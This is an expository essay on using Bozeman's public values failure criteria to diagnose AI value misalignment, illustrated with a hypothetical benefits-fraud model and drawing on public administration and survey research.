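# Public values failure as a diagnosis of AI value misalignment

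## AI value misalignment, public values and market failure

Value misalignment is a gap between the effects of an AI system in use and the values it ought to serve. Most research on it comes from computer scientists, who look for the gap inside the system. Researchers in public administration, the study of how governments carry out their work, have examined a related problem, which is how to tell when a society fails to deliver what its members agree they owe one another. One of them, Barry Bozeman, calls this public values failure and set out criteria for diagnosing it in 2002. Whether those criteria can also diagnose a misaligned AI system depends on what is misaligned, and with what.

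Suppose a benefits agency pays housing support to 100,000 households, and 2,000 of the claims are fraudulent. The agency buys a model to sort claims into honest and fraudulent, under a contract that requires at least 95% accuracy. In its first year the model flags 5,000 households as fraudulent. Of these, 1,000 are committing fraud and 4,000 are eligible, but the agency's payment system stops the money for all of them. The model also misses the other 1,000 frauds. Something here is misaligned, but it is not obvious what, because the model made 5,000 mistakes in 100,000 claims and so met its target exactly.

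### Four places where the fault can lie

One candidate is the model's learned behaviour. A machine-learning model learns patterns from past cases, and these may not be the ones its makers intended. This model might handle old claims well but make errors when many seasonal workers, whose earnings vary from month to month, start to claim. Nobody asked for those errors, and a better-written target would not have prevented them. The agency would have to retrain or replace the model.

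Alternatively, the model does what its developers trained it to do, and the fault lies in the objective. The contract counts a missed fraud and a wrongly suspended household as one mistake each, though the first costs the agency some money and the second may cause a family to lose its home. The target is also poor because a model that flagged nobody would make only 2,000 mistakes and score 98%.

Even with this model and this target, much of the harm depends on what the organisation does with a flag. The agency chose to connect the flags directly to the payment system. If a caseworker had checked each flag before any payment stopped, most of the 4,000 households would have received a phone call instead of losing their payment.

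The agency may in turn have worked within laws or market conditions that made the harm likely. A statute might let it suspend payments before hearing from the claimant. The software supplier might earn a fee for every suspension and have no competitor. A conscientious manager could not fix either problem alone.

A rough way to locate the fault is to ask what would have to change for the harm to stop. Often there is more than one answer. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) describes a similar scheme, full-stack alignment, with three layers: the technical system, the organisation that deploys it and the wider society. Its main lesson is that a system can do what its operator intends and still cause social harm. The scheme puts the system's objective and its learned behaviour together in the technical layer. Separating them is useful for a benefits agency, because the objective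 is written in a contract that a minister can read and amend, while learned behaviour can be discovered only through testing.

### Misaligned with whom?

The agency's finance director could judge the same year a success. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) builds this relativity into the definition of misalignment. It starts from the principal-agent framework in economics, which describes what can go wrong when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent), as owners do to managers. Conflicting aims are neither necessary nor sufficient for trouble in this framework. A well-drafted contract can get even a selfish agent to serve the principal's interests if she can observe everything that matters, while an agent who shares her aims may still act against her interests by accident if she can't. Unlike a human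 agent, an AI system starts with no values of its own. Its objective comes from people, who cannot write it down completely and correctly. So for LaCroix, either a badly specified objective or a gap in information can cause misalignment by itself.

LaCroix sorts misalignment along three axes: objectives, information and principals. The objectives axis covers how well the formal target stands in for the true goal, and the agency's 95% rule fails here. The information axis covers what people can find out about the system, which LaCroix divides using terms from economics. Adverse selection occurs if the agency cannot judge, before it buys, how the model will perform on the agency's claimants. Moral hazard occurs if the agency cannot observe how the model reaches its results, and non-verifiability if neither the agency nor a court can establish whether the outputs serve the intended goal. LaCroix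 matches this axis to what machine-learning researchers call inner alignment, roughly whether a trained model has learned the objective its developers set. The match is loose, because a gap in information better explains why nobody corrects a model's learned behaviour than why that behaviour went wrong.

The principals axis concerns whose goals count. LaCroix separates shareholders, defined broadly to include developers, companies, regulators and users, from stakeholders, the people the system affects. Someone can be both, but the most consequential misalignment arises when the two groups consist of different people. LaCroix's main example is predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur. Nobody can observe future crime, so developers use past arrests as a substitute. Arrests are a better record of where the police were active than of where crime took place. The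 software therefore sends more officers to neighbourhoods that already had many, the officers make more arrests, and later versions of the model learn from those arrests. The residents affected have the least access to any means of correcting the problem.

On this account, alignment is "always relative and always partial". A system can be well aligned with its owner and badly aligned with other people. LaCroix considers the idea of complete alignment incoherent for a sufficiently complex system. Narrow systems come closer to it, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, which had an easily formalised goal and few people with a direct stake in it. LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect a more diverse set of people. The fraud model is hard to place on that scale because its task is narrow but it affects 100,000 very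 different households.

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, turn the same relativity into a number. They take a population of agents, human or artificial, and one problem area, and define misalignment as the probability that two agents drawn at random hold incompatible goals. If a population of n agents splits into two camps of sizes a and b with mutually exclusive goals, the score is

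2ab / n(n − 1)

and with more than two goals one adds up this term for every pair of camps. For goals that conflict only in part, Kierans and colleagues multiply each pair's degree of conflict, from 0 to 1, by the geometric mean of the importance that the two agents attach to the matter, and then average over all pairs.

The worked example has three agents: a shopper, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. For groceries, the agents' goals are much the same, and the misalignment score is 0.09. For household goods, the shopper wants to avoid impulse buying, the retailer wants to shift stock and the recommender maximises the value of the basket, so the score rises to 0.42. If the analyst leaves the shopper out of the population, the household score falls to about 0.25 on the same inputs, while the grocery score barely changes. Kierans and colleagues chose the inputs for illustration,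 so the scores don't describe real shops, but they show how much the result can depend on whom the analyst includes.

This score has two drawbacks in the benefits agency case. It peaks when the opposing camps are equal in size, so harm to a minority hardly raises it. If the 4,000 wrongly suspended households were in total conflict with the other 96,000, the score would be only about 0.08. It also does not distinguish goals that deserve support from goals that do not, so a fraudster's wish to keep claiming benefits counts as much as an eligible family's wish to keep its home.

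So the diagnosis needs a standard for the values a system *ought* to serve, and alignment research has been slow to supply one. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most do not define values and instead use preferences as a stand-in, such as which of two outputs a person picks. Smart and colleagues drew their sample from works that cite four well-known papers, three of which are about training models on human preferences or feedback. This favours papers that rely on preferences, but it does not explain why so few of them define values.

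### Market failure and the reply to it

Economics has its own standard, market failure, which occurs when prices do not reflect real value and markets therefore allocate goods inefficiently. For example, a paper mill that empties its waste into a river pays for timber and wages but not for the fish the waste kills downstream. Its paper sells too cheaply, and the mill makes more of it than it would if the price covered the full cost. Economists call such a cost to outsiders a negative externality, and a tax on the waste could correct the price.

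The fraud model partly fits this pattern. The supplier and the agency agreed on a price, and the households that lost their money had no part in the deal. But if the only problem were an uncounted cost, a large enough saving for the agency would make up for it. Many people would say that an eligible household has a right to its support however much the agency saves, and "inefficient" seems the wrong word for taking that support away.

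The market standard nevertheless strongly influenced how governments saw their role. According to *Putting value creation back into "public value"*, conventional economics holds that the private sector creates value and limits the state to correcting market failures. In the early 1990s, reformers were also pressing public managers to copy private ones by focusing on customers and measuring performance quantitatively. Mark Moore of Harvard University began working on the idea of public value at that time. In *Public Value Accounting*, Moore (2014) recalls the simple analogy behind it: if private managers use private assets to produce value for shareholders, public managers should use public assets to produce value for citizens.

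The analogy came from business, but Moore rejected the picture of the citizen as a customer. In *Reflections on The Public Value Project*, Moore (2018) points out that people who receive benefits usually do not pay for them, and that the state rations benefits and attaches conditions to them. Many other people deal with a public office because it imposes a duty on them, such as paying tax or ceasing to pollute. Their satisfaction is largely irrelevant, and the most the office can expect from them is "grudging compliance".

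Bozeman's reply, *Public Values and Public Interest* (2007), had more to do with policy than with management. It challenged the economic individualism that dominated policymaking, often at the expense of the common good. In *Public Values*, Beck Jørgensen and Rutgers (2015) call the renewed interest in public values a "counter movement" to late twentieth-century public administration, though they add that the interest itself is among the oldest in political thought.

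### Public values and public value

These two replies left the field with two terms that differ by one letter. The plural, *public values*, is Bozeman's. Nabatchi (2011), in *Exploring the Public Values Universe*, quotes his definition, in which public values provide "normative consensus" on "the rights, benefits, and prerogatives to which citizens should (and should not) be entitled", "the obligations of citizens to society, the state, and one another", and "the principles on which governments and policies should be based". All three apply to the benefits agency. People who qualify for support should receive it, claimants should tell the truth, and the state should hear people before it penalises them.

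Public values differ from public opinion, which can swing with a week of headlines about benefit cheats. Public values generally change only over generations and after great social change. They are also not the sum of private values. Bozeman describes a value as a personal judgement, part knowledge and part emotion, that a person does not easily give up. A caseworker may sincerely judge that claimants ought to feel ashamed, but that remains a private value unless society comes to share it. Bozeman also distinguishes public values from the public interest, which *Private and public values of innovation* describes as the outcomes that best serve a society's well-being.

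*Public value*, in the singular, is Moore's term for what public managers create for citizens. In Nabatchi's summary, they create it with a strategy that has political legitimacy and support, that the organisation can carry out, and that is of real worth to citizens. Moore adds that the public judges that worth through democratic processes, though these are imperfect. Managers must account for the state's authority as well as its money, and for whether the state treated people justly as well as for the results. A manager who followed this advice would have to report the fraud model's savings together with the power to suspend payments and the injustice to 4,000 households.

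Bozeman and Johnson (2015), in *The Political Economy of Public Values*, classify Moore's approach as "management improvement" and write that it has "no specific take on normative public values". This is slightly unfair to Moore, who gives justice a central place, but the two approaches do differ. Moore leaves a public to work out case by case what is valuable, and offers managers a method for acting on the answer. Bozeman starts from rights and obligations that a society already accepts, so he can say when the society has fallen short of them. Public values failure occurs when neither the market nor the public sector provides what is needed to achieve a public value, and Bozeman's failure criteria are conditions for diagnosing it. The case of the agency's 4,000 households would be a candidate, since the state has stopped paying them and no firm has a reason to pay them.

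The definition of public values depends heavily on consensus, but Nabatchi stresses that pluralistic societies divide deeply over public values, and quotes Bozeman to the same effect. Values that everyone accepts can also conflict. Nearly everyone may agree that eligible people should get their support and that nobody should steal from public funds. Anyone who adjusts a fraud model's threshold trades one of these values against the other, and the definition does not specify which should take priority.

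## How public values are identified and ranked

An analyst must name a public value before showing that it has failed. In the benefits agency's case this is easy, since most people would accept that eligible households should receive their support. Other cases are harder, and researchers do not agree on how to identify public values, which Fukumoto and Bozeman (2019), in *Public Values Theory*, call the "identification problem". Researchers have looked for these values in laws, official statements, scholarly publications and the answers of citizens. The choice of source affects which values an analyst finds, and only some of these sources can help to rank them.

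### Laws and official statements

Nelson (2026), in *What Do We Want From AI?*, finds public values in constitutions, major statutes and court decisions, as well as in monuments, speeches and songs. The legal texts have more authority because they came out of long political argument and compromise, and they bind the government, so a household that lost its payment can cite a clause against the agency. Nelson also traces many US regulators to a few widely held values. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, grew out of shared dismay at quack medicines and adulterated food.

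Nabatchi points out, however, that politicians who cannot agree tend to pass laws with ambiguous language and contradictory guidelines, so administrators have to settle the conflicts themselves. For example, a benefits statute may leave the agency to set the threshold for its fraud model.

Policy statements and codes of ethics are usually more specific about how officials should behave. *Viešųjų vertybių inventorizacija*, a Lithuanian study, examines the country's 1992 constitution, its main civil service laws and the ethics codes of 17 public institutions. Codes also allow comparisons between countries. In *Framework 1*, a textbook chapter on public sector values, Anderson reports that Canada's public sector gives openness a high priority, while South Korea's does not and puts more emphasis on robustness, which includes stability and reliability. But Anderson also warns that people may profess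 one value and act on another, or act on values they have never thought about. A code is good evidence of what an organisation wants its staff to value, but it is weaker evidence of what they do value and reveals little about whether citizens agree.

### Scholars' inventories

The Lithuanian study started from a list of values that Beck Jørgensen and Bozeman (2007) compiled in *Public Values: An Inventory* from scholarly publications of 1990 to 2003. They sorted the values into seven categories, three of which concern how public administrators relate to leaders, to citizens and to their wider environment. These examples come from Anderson's summary.

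| Category | Examples of values |
|---|---|
| Contribution to society | Common good, human dignity, sustainability, regime stability |
| Transformation of interests into decisions | Majority rule, citizen involvement, protection of minorities |
| Administrators and leaders | Loyalty, accountability, responsiveness |
| Administrators and their environment | Openness or secrecy, advocacy or neutrality, competitiveness or cooperativeness |
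| Inside the organisation | Robustness, innovation, productivity, self-development of employees |
| Behaviour of employees | Accountability, honesty, integrity |
| Administrators and citizens | Legality, equity, dialogue, user orientation |

The inventory's breadth is useful because it covers values an analyst might overlook. It would remind someone who had considered only bias in the fraud model to ask whether the agency gave claimants a hearing (dialogue) and whether the system copes when claimants' circumstances change (robustness). But the breadth also makes diagnosis harder. Openness and secrecy share an entry, and responsiveness appears in three of the seven categories. Legality counts against suspending 4,000 eligible households and productivity counts in favour of automatic checks, but the inventory does not rank one above the other.

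An inventory of this kind is also doubtful evidence of consensus. A value's appearance in scholarly publications shows only that scholars discuss it, and Fukumoto and Bozeman note that empirical research in this literature has tended to study the preferences of public employees. According to Anderson, the cultures behind the inventory were also mostly European and Anglo-Saxon, and other societies may honour entirely different values.

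A more recent list is much shorter. Nelson and Bozeman (2025), in *Advanced Introduction to Innovation and Public Values*, examine how new technologies affect public values, and Nelson's essay gives the nine values around which they built their framework:

- public health
- environmental health
- public safety
- national security
- widely shared economic prosperity
- democratic governance
- the rule of law
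- equal rights
- civil liberties

Nelson suggests using the nine public values as a map of issues to consider when people design, deploy and regulate a technology. This newer tool is a list, like the lists of AI ethics principles that Nelson criticises as too abstract, and Nelson concedes that people also disagree about what public values mean in particular contexts, especially where the technology is new. But the nine values describe the condition of a society, whereas many AI principles, such as explainability, describe a property of a system. A fully explainable fraud model could still leave eligible families without money, and an analyst who started with "widely shared economic prosperity" would be more likely to look at the families first.

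### What citizens agree on

If public values rest on consensus, it seems natural to ask the public. Bozeman (2019), in *Public Values: Citizens' Perspective*, surveyed more than 2,000 US citizens about what does and does not count as a public value, and separated "consensus" values from "contested" ones. Nelson reports the level of support:

- Over 90% of respondents supported freedom of speech, freedom of religion, physical liberty, equal access to civil rights, gender equality, and physical safety and security.
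- More than 80% supported privacy, economic opportunity, access to health care and the protection of minority interests.

This is a lot of agreement for a country as polarised as the United States, and it is probably the best single piece of evidence that public values exist outside the academic literature. Bozeman describes it more cautiously than Nelson does, as agreement on "a handful of putative public values". Bozeman also gave respondents vignettes, short descriptions of a situation that calls for a decision, and found that their responses were inconsistent when they had to apply the values. *Is health care a public value?*, which also draws on a survey of more than 2,000 US citizens, develops a theory of "public values dissonance" to deal with individuals' incongruent beliefs.

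Health care is a useful test because agreement that it is a public value passes 80%, yet it remains politically divisive. In *Public Values Leadership*, Bozeman and Crow explain such cases generally by saying that nearly everyone agrees on core public values but people agree less on how to obtain them. This disagreement does limited damage to diagnosis, because people who disagree about how to pay for hospitals can still recognise that a sick person has gone without treatment.

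Bozeman's definition of public values requires consensus but sets no percentage for it. If the threshold is 90% agreement, gender equality is a public value and privacy is not, but at 80% both are. Whether an analyst finds a failure in a government face-recognition system could therefore depend on a threshold that nobody has justified.

A single survey also cannot show that a value lasts, and public values are supposed to differ from public opinion partly because they change more slowly. Repeated surveys are better for measuring stability. The research group More in Common has regularly asked Americans about free speech for eight years, and its *How Americans View Free Speech* describes consistent support. But free speech is among the most secure values on Bozeman's list, so its stability is weak evidence about values whose place on the list is less certain, such as privacy.

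### What happens when citizens must choose

Respondents who rate values one at a time can support all of them. Jacoby (2014), in *Is There a Culture War?*, used a 2006 survey to study how Americans choose among seven values: freedom, equality, economic security, social order, morality, individualism and patriotism. Their rankings varied so much that Jacoby rejected the idea of a consensus on fundamental principles, and the differences followed political lines. This shows that people can widely approve of several values and still disagree deeply about their order. It does not directly refute Bozeman, because "individualism" and "morality" are looser and more partisan ideas than freedom of religion.

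In *Which Public Values are Most Important?*, Favero, Jensen and colleagues (2025) asked a representative US sample about four values in public administration: equity, efficiency, representation and effectiveness. All four had broad support, but more liberal respondents valued equity and representation over efficiency and effectiveness.

According to IDP's summary of the study, *What are the most important public values?*, Favero and colleagues surveyed 814 people and subtracted each person's rating of one value from their rating of another. Someone who rated equity two points above efficiency would score +2 on that pair. This helps to correct for some respondents' tendency to rate everything highly. A shift of one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread in a group) towards liberal ideology was associated with a 0.406-unit increase in the preference for equity over efficiency.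 Equity was also the most polarising of the four values. Liberals and conservatives may therefore want to set the fraud model's threshold differently, even if they all want to catch fraud and pay eligible families.

### An experiment on automated decisions

None of these surveys asked about AI, but Schiff, Schiff and Pierson (2021) did in an experiment reported in *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*. They asked how people judge a government when its automated decision system (software that makes, or advises on, decisions about individuals) lacks fairness, transparency or human responsiveness.

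In June 2019, 1,460 American adults completed the survey online. Schiff and colleagues recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly gave each person one of eight vignettes. Half described a local child welfare department that uses an algorithm to predict a child's risk of abuse or neglect. The other half described a local court that uses an algorithm to predict whether a detainee will fail to appear for trial, which affects whether the detainee is released without bail. Both scenarios were based on real systems, including a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

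Within each setting, one vignette described a biased algorithm, another an algorithm whose workings were hidden from the officials who relied on it, and another a loss of human contact. A control vignette described the algorithm without any of these failures. The vignettes were written like news coverage, and between 176 and 190 people read each version. Because readers were randomly assigned to versions, Schiff and colleagues could conclude that the vignettes caused the differences between the groups' answers.

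Respondents then rated their feelings about the government's use of the algorithm, their trust in its decisions and its effect on the quality of services, each on a scale from −10 to 10. They also rated how much they expected the algorithm to affect them personally, on a seven-point scale. The table shows the average difference from the control group, adjusted for characteristics such as age, education and political affiliation. An asterisk marks effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

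| Failure in the vignette | Feelings | Trust | Quality of services | Personal impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −1.50* | −1.33* | −1.58* | −0.26* |
| Lack of transparency | −1.09* | −0.84* | −1.05* | −0.14 |
| Lack of human responsiveness | −0.78* | −0.41 | −0.73 | −0.17 |

The effects of bias ranged from 0.23 standard deviations for personal impact to 0.31 for quality. A lack of transparency lowered the three main ratings by between 0.16 and 0.21 standard deviations, which Schiff and colleagues round up to a quarter in their summary. They conclude that the public cares most about fairness, then transparency, then human responsiveness.

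The top of that ranking is less certain than the bottom. Bias and a lack of transparency differ by 0.42 points on the measure of feelings, but the standard error of each estimate (a measure of its sampling uncertainty) is about 0.38, so the gap could easily be chance. The gap between bias and a loss of human contact is larger and less likely to be chance. People may have reacted weakly to losing human contact because they would miss a sympathetic official but be glad to avoid an arbitrary or prejudiced one. Schiff and colleagues recognised this possibility before they ran the survey.

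Schiff and colleagues had expected respondents to worry more about failures affecting children than about failures affecting detainees, but they found no statistically significant difference. Conservatives viewed the algorithms more favourably than liberals did overall, but the failures lowered both groups' ratings by similar amounts and in the same order. Schiff and colleagues infer that liberals and conservatives share these values. This may be right, but dividing the sample by setting or ideology makes each group smaller, so a real difference is harder to detect.

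The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result looks at odds with the political divisions that Favero and colleagues found. Respondents in the experiment did not have to give up anything for fairness. They compared a biased algorithm with one that had no described fault, and a conservative who puts efficiency first can still dislike bias that brings no benefit. If a vignette had offered a fairer algorithm that missed more cases of abuse, the two political groups might have reacted differently.

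The survey's respondents were Mechanical Turk workers, who tend to be younger, more liberal and more often male than other Americans. Schiff and colleagues cite evidence that liberals and conservatives on the platform hold similar attitudes to liberals and conservatives elsewhere, but they accept that the results may not generalise across age groups and education levels. The scenarios were hypothetical, and each contained a single failure, whereas a real system may be both opaque and biased. The survey also dates from 2019, before most people had used a chatbot.

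A more basic limit is that the experiment does not test whether Bozeman's criteria diagnose anything. Schiff and colleagues present it as an application of public values failure and mention Bozeman's criteria, of which they count seven, but they chose their three values from scholarly literature, media discussion and a study of AI ethics documents. Fairness and transparency are standard items on AI principle lists, and a researcher who had never heard of Bozeman could have run the same experiment from such a list. No vignette described benefit hoarding or a short time horizon, and respondents did not judge whether markets and government had both failed to provide something. The experiment shows that people rate a government lower when its algorithm is biased or opaque.

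Schiff and colleagues also treat public opinion as arguably the most important basis for judging whether a failure has occurred. This is hard to reconcile with Bozeman's distinction between public values and public opinion. If a majority stopped minding that an algorithm was biased against a minority, survey ratings would recover, but the minority's right to equal treatment would be no better protected.

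Later surveys only partly support the ranking. In the Netherlands, Driessen, van de Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Public values for digital technologies*, found that most citizens were positive about digital technologies but concerned, especially about security and privacy. Neither was among the three values in the American experiment. The Dutch survey covered digital technologies in general, so it does not contradict Schiff and colleagues, but it suggests that fairness came first partly because of which values it was compared with.

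### Deliberation and observation

Another drawback of questionnaires is that people must answer on the spot, often about technology they have never considered. Nelson therefore recommends deliberative methods, in which citizens learn about a technology, discuss it with others and take time to work out their priorities and reasons. Positions reached this way should be less likely to change with the news. Participants can also raise values that the organisers did not think to include.

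*Public values assessment as a practice* (Huijbregts, George and Bekkers, 2021), a review of 114 studies, describes several exercises for identifying or ranking public values. In Germany, organisers of a public value forum on energy policy drew up policy options and a "value tree", which broke broad objectives into specific attributes. Participants then used the tree to evaluate the options. This produces something close to a ranking, along with a record of how people arrived at it. In the Nantes area of France, researchers held focus groups with the managers, staff and customers of publicly owned water utilities, and identified 33 specific public values related to water. A British project on the energy system combined deliberative workshops with a nationally representative survey, which offsets the main weakness of workshops, that their few participants may not resemble the wider public.

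Huijbregts and colleagues found that 62% of the studies in their review used a purely quantitative design and that 43% followed an economic logic. In South Korea, for example, researchers asked households how much they would pay to clean up contaminated soil. This method measures worth in money, so it is poorly suited to rights that people hold regardless of price. The review also included studies of "social" and "societal" values, and many came from environmental research, so its figures do not describe Bozeman's tradition alone. Researchers asked citizens in slightly under half of the studies and officials, experts or other specialists in about a quarter. In 17%, they relied only on existing data.

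Each of the 114 studies assessed values at a single point in time, so none can show whether a value lasts. Fukumoto and Bozeman recommend longitudinal and historical studies, which would follow values over time.

Even a sound public ranking of values may have little effect on what an organisation does with AI. Professor Madalina Busuioc of VU Amsterdam argued in a February 2026 lecture, summarised in Leiden University's *Professor Madalina Busuioc on AI as a ‘go-to’ solution* (2026), that sustained hype and promises of efficiency lead governments to adopt AI whether or not it suits the task or the institution. If so, governments often prioritise efficiency before anyone compares it with other values.

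In *Getting the Priorities Straight*, Oostvogel, Young and Klievink studied part of this process in the radiology department of a Dutch academic hospital, between the decision to adopt an AI system and its implementation. They used ethnographic fieldwork (observing people in their workplace), interviews and documents. Public values and the adoption process influenced each other, so the values were not a fixed, external standard. Values that people held for their own sake were also linked to values that served as a means to something else. The decision had come from above, which affected how people perceived the values at stake. Oostvogel and colleagues also stress that a public organisation must ensure public values are safeguarded when it works with a private partner.

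One department cannot show how common this is, and radiology differs a good deal from welfare or policing. But the case is a reason to be careful with documents from the time of purchase, because a hospital or benefits agency may rank its values differently by the time its staff start to use the system.

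## The criteria for public values failure

Economists diagnose market failure using a short list of conditions, such as uncounted costs to outsiders, monopoly, or buyers who know much less than sellers. Bozeman (2002) drew up a comparable list for public values in *Public-Value Failure*. Its criteria, initially seven, are for cases in which a market is efficient but people still lack something their society agrees it owes them. The table gives the condition for each criterion and the kind of evidence that would establish it.

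| Criterion | Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Values articulation and aggregation | Political and social processes are too weak for citizens to express a public value and have it count in decisions | Decisions without a vote, hearing or consultation; objections that reached nobody with power to act |
| Imperfect monopoly | A private party provides something that society has judged a proper monopoly of government | A law or settled practice that reserves the function to the state, and a contract that hands it over |
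| Benefit hoarding | A person or group captures goods that should be available to the public and so limits their distribution | Figures on who receives the goods, and the rule, price or technical lock that keeps others out |
| Scarcity of providers | People agree that the public should have a good, but nobody is available to supply it | Waiting lists, unfilled posts, closed services |
| Short time horizon | Decision-makers take a short-term view where a longer one shows the action to be contrary to a public value | The period that their analysis covered, and the effects that fell outside it |
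| Substitutability versus conservation | A policy treats a resource as replaceable, or relies on compensation for its loss, although no satisfactory substitute exists | The terms of the replacement or payment, and what it fails to restore |
| Threat to subsistence | Market transactions endanger people's basic means of living | Loss of income, food, housing or health that follows from the transaction |

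### The seven criteria in use

The US Congress of the 1950s shows how values articulation and aggregation can break down. Committee chairs held their posts by seniority, and many came from Southern districts where they faced no serious opponent. A few of them could delay civil-rights bills for years. To meet this criterion, the analyst has to show that a widely held value never reached the people who decided, or that they could safely ignore it. Losing a vote is not enough, since every democratic decision disappoints someone.

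An imperfect monopoly occurs when government has lost a monopoly it ought to have, whereas economists usually treat monopoly itself as the fault. A company that negotiates a secret agreement with a foreign ruler on matters of state is a fairly clear case. Bozeman's 2007 book also discusses the privatisation of prisons, defence, Social Security and water supplies. Prisons are harder to judge, because several governments pay companies to run them and many of their citizens see nothing improper in it. A contract also has to hand over the function itself to meet the criterion, so hiring a firm to print tax forms does not count, since the firm is not collecting taxes.

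The same book illustrates benefit hoarding with a chapter on genetically modified foods and the "terminator gene", a modification that makes a crop's seeds sterile. Farmers who grow such a crop cannot save seed from the harvest and must buy it again each year. This suits the seed market, because companies can more easily recover the cost of developing a variety. But many poor farmers depend on saved seed, and the US Department of Agriculture had helped develop the technology with public money. The example is weak evidence, because no company ever sold terminator seeds and farmers could have kept planting ordinary varieties. To establish benefit hoarding, a study would have to show that people could no longer get the good in practice, not just that profits were high.

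Landsat, the US programme of satellites that record images of the Earth's land surface, can serve as an example of scarcity of providers. Congress passed a law to commercialise the programme in 1984 and was debating the law's shortcomings by 1991, according to Resources for the Future's *Remote Sensing of Earth from Space*. In between, a private operator called EOSAT ran Landsat, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The images help oil companies find deposits, but they also help researchers monitor the environment, and researchers have much smaller budgets. The National Academies' *Data from Publicly Funded Research* describes great concern among scientists and educators about the pressure to commercialise scientific data. Landsat did have a provider, though, and the problem was the price it charged, so the case fits benefit hoarding about as well.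 Because several of the criteria overlap in this way, the number that a case meets is a poor measure of how bad it is.

Suppose next that a river authority deepens a channel after counting twenty years of income from shipping and tourism, and that the dredging destroys the river's spawning grounds over fifty years. The authority has used a short time horizon, a mistake that standard economic methods make easy because they discount future effects. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a loss of $1 million fifty years from now counts as about $87,000 today. Bozeman, in *The Social Implications of Public Science Policy*, a set of slides from around 2007, notes that neoclassical economic models have difficulty with goods that are public, have no substitute and matter to future generations. But the analyst must show that the authority could have foreseen the damage, since otherwise every decision that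 turned out badly would count as short-sighted.

US wetlands policy illustrates the criterion on substitutability. It aims at "no net loss", so a developer may fill in a marsh if someone restores or creates another elsewhere. The total area stays the same on paper, but the new marsh may lack the old one's species, and it does nothing to slow floods in the town beside the old one. Nearly everything is unique in some respect, so a difference between the two marshes counts as a public values failure only if it affects a public value, as the loss of flood protection affects public safety.

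The 2002 article devotes a section to the sale of human organs, which bears most directly on the subsistence criterion. Suppose a labourer sells a kidney to pay off a debt. Buyer and seller agree, the price balances supply and demand, and a patient survives who might have died. By the market standard, this is a success. The objection is that only desperation would lead the labourer to sell, and that the operation may leave her unable to do the heavy work she depends on for a living. Defenders of a regulated market reply that a ban leaves the labourer in debt and the patient on a waiting list. Evidence about sellers' health and income in the years after the operation would help show whether such sales threaten subsistence, but not whether selling a kidney is degrading, which the original criterion did not cover.

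### How the list changed

Bozeman's slides list eight criteria, worded as standards to meet, so "scarcity of providers" becomes "provider availability". The added criterion is imperfect public information, which occurs when too little transparency keeps citizens from making informed judgements. Bozeman adapted it from economics, where a market can fail because buyers cannot tell what they are buying. The public version protects people as citizens, who may need to know how a prison treats its inmates even though they will never buy its services or be held there.

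The slides also extend the subsistence criterion to human dignity, especially that of vulnerable people. They cite the "Belmont Code", better known as the Belmont Report, a US statement of ethical principles for research on human beings. A kidney sale might then count as a failure even if the seller prospered. This extension makes the criterion harder to apply, because an analyst can count lost income, but people disagree about what offends dignity. Findings about subsistence and findings about dignity should therefore not be treated as interchangeable.

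In 2015, Bozeman and Johnson proposed two more criteria, the public sphere and progressive opportunity. They define the public sphere as "open public communication and deliberation" about public values and collective action on them. Other scholars had used the term for the place where such discussion happens, such as a meeting hall or a website. Bozeman and Johnson treat that place as an institution that makes the value possible. They regard the public sphere as a "precursor value", because a democracy needs open discussion to work out what its other public values are.

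Progressive opportunity means social conditions that give people an equal ability to use their talents and reach their own goals. It usually involves redressing structural inequalities, some of which date far back in a country's history. It is close to equality but not the same. Two children with different talents may end up with very different incomes even if society gave both a fair chance, and two equally able children may earn the same even though one had to overcome far more. Bozeman and Johnson see the growing dominance of markets in social choices as a threat to both opportunity and the public sphere.

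These additions blur the difference between a public value and a failure criterion. Bozeman and Johnson call them "cornerstone public values" as well as criteria, and the slides list all eight criteria under the heading "Public Value". If open deliberation serves as both, the diagnosis becomes circular, since any restriction on debate is a failure by definition. The public sphere works better as a criterion when the analyst applies it to some other value, for example by asking whether a ban on reporting from prisons stops citizens from discussing prisoners' safety. Used this way, it resembles values articulation, though discussion can be free and still have no effect on what a government decides.

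### The status of the criteria

The market-failure list has a theoretical basis that Bozeman's lacks. Economists can prove that competitive markets allocate goods efficiently under certain conditions, and the standard market failures are violations of those conditions. No similar theorem links the public values criteria. Bozeman proposes them as warning signs, so a society could pass every test and still fail to achieve a public value. The additions of 2007 and 2015 are a good reason not to treat any version as exhaustive.

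Bozeman's criteria are meant to improve deliberation, not to serve as a decision rule. A cost-benefit analysis gives each option a number, and an official can choose the option with the highest one. The criteria have no weights, so they cannot determine whether a small threat to subsistence matters more than a large case of benefit hoarding. Bozeman and Sarewitz (2005), in *Public values and public failure in US science policy*, argue that economic reasoning shifts debate from the political questions of "why?" and "to what end?" to the economic question of "how much?". The criteria give people debating a policy a way to return to the political questions.

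Much of this work came from the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO), a research centre at Arizona State University. CSPO's *New Tools for Science Policy* describes a collection that includes the 2005 article as "no more than the smallest first step" towards a new research agenda.

Diagnosing a public values failure also leaves the remedy open. It does not imply that government should take over, because on Bozeman's definition the public sector has already fallen short.

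### The grid of market and public failure

Bozeman's grid classifies cases by market success or failure and by public success or failure. "Public failure" means public values failure, not only a failure of government. These examples illustrate the four combinations.

| | Public success | Public failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Market success** | Bakeries compete, and nearly everyone can afford bread | Kidneys sell at a price that balances supply and demand, but the sellers can no longer work |
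| **Market failure** | Parents would buy too few polio vaccines because much of the benefit goes to other families, so the state vaccinates every child | A factory poisons a river, and no regulator stops it |

The criteria are most useful when market success coincides with public failure. An economist who looked only for market failure would see no reason to intervene in the kidney market. The poisoned river is a failure by both standards, so the public values criteria add less there.

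The slides place eight examples on the grid, including polio inoculation, higher education and the commercialisation of the internet. Tobacco sales appear twice, for 1950 and 2007. Cigarettes were much the same product in both years, but by 2007 people knew far more about the harm they do, so any judgement of public failure has to specify the year it applies to.

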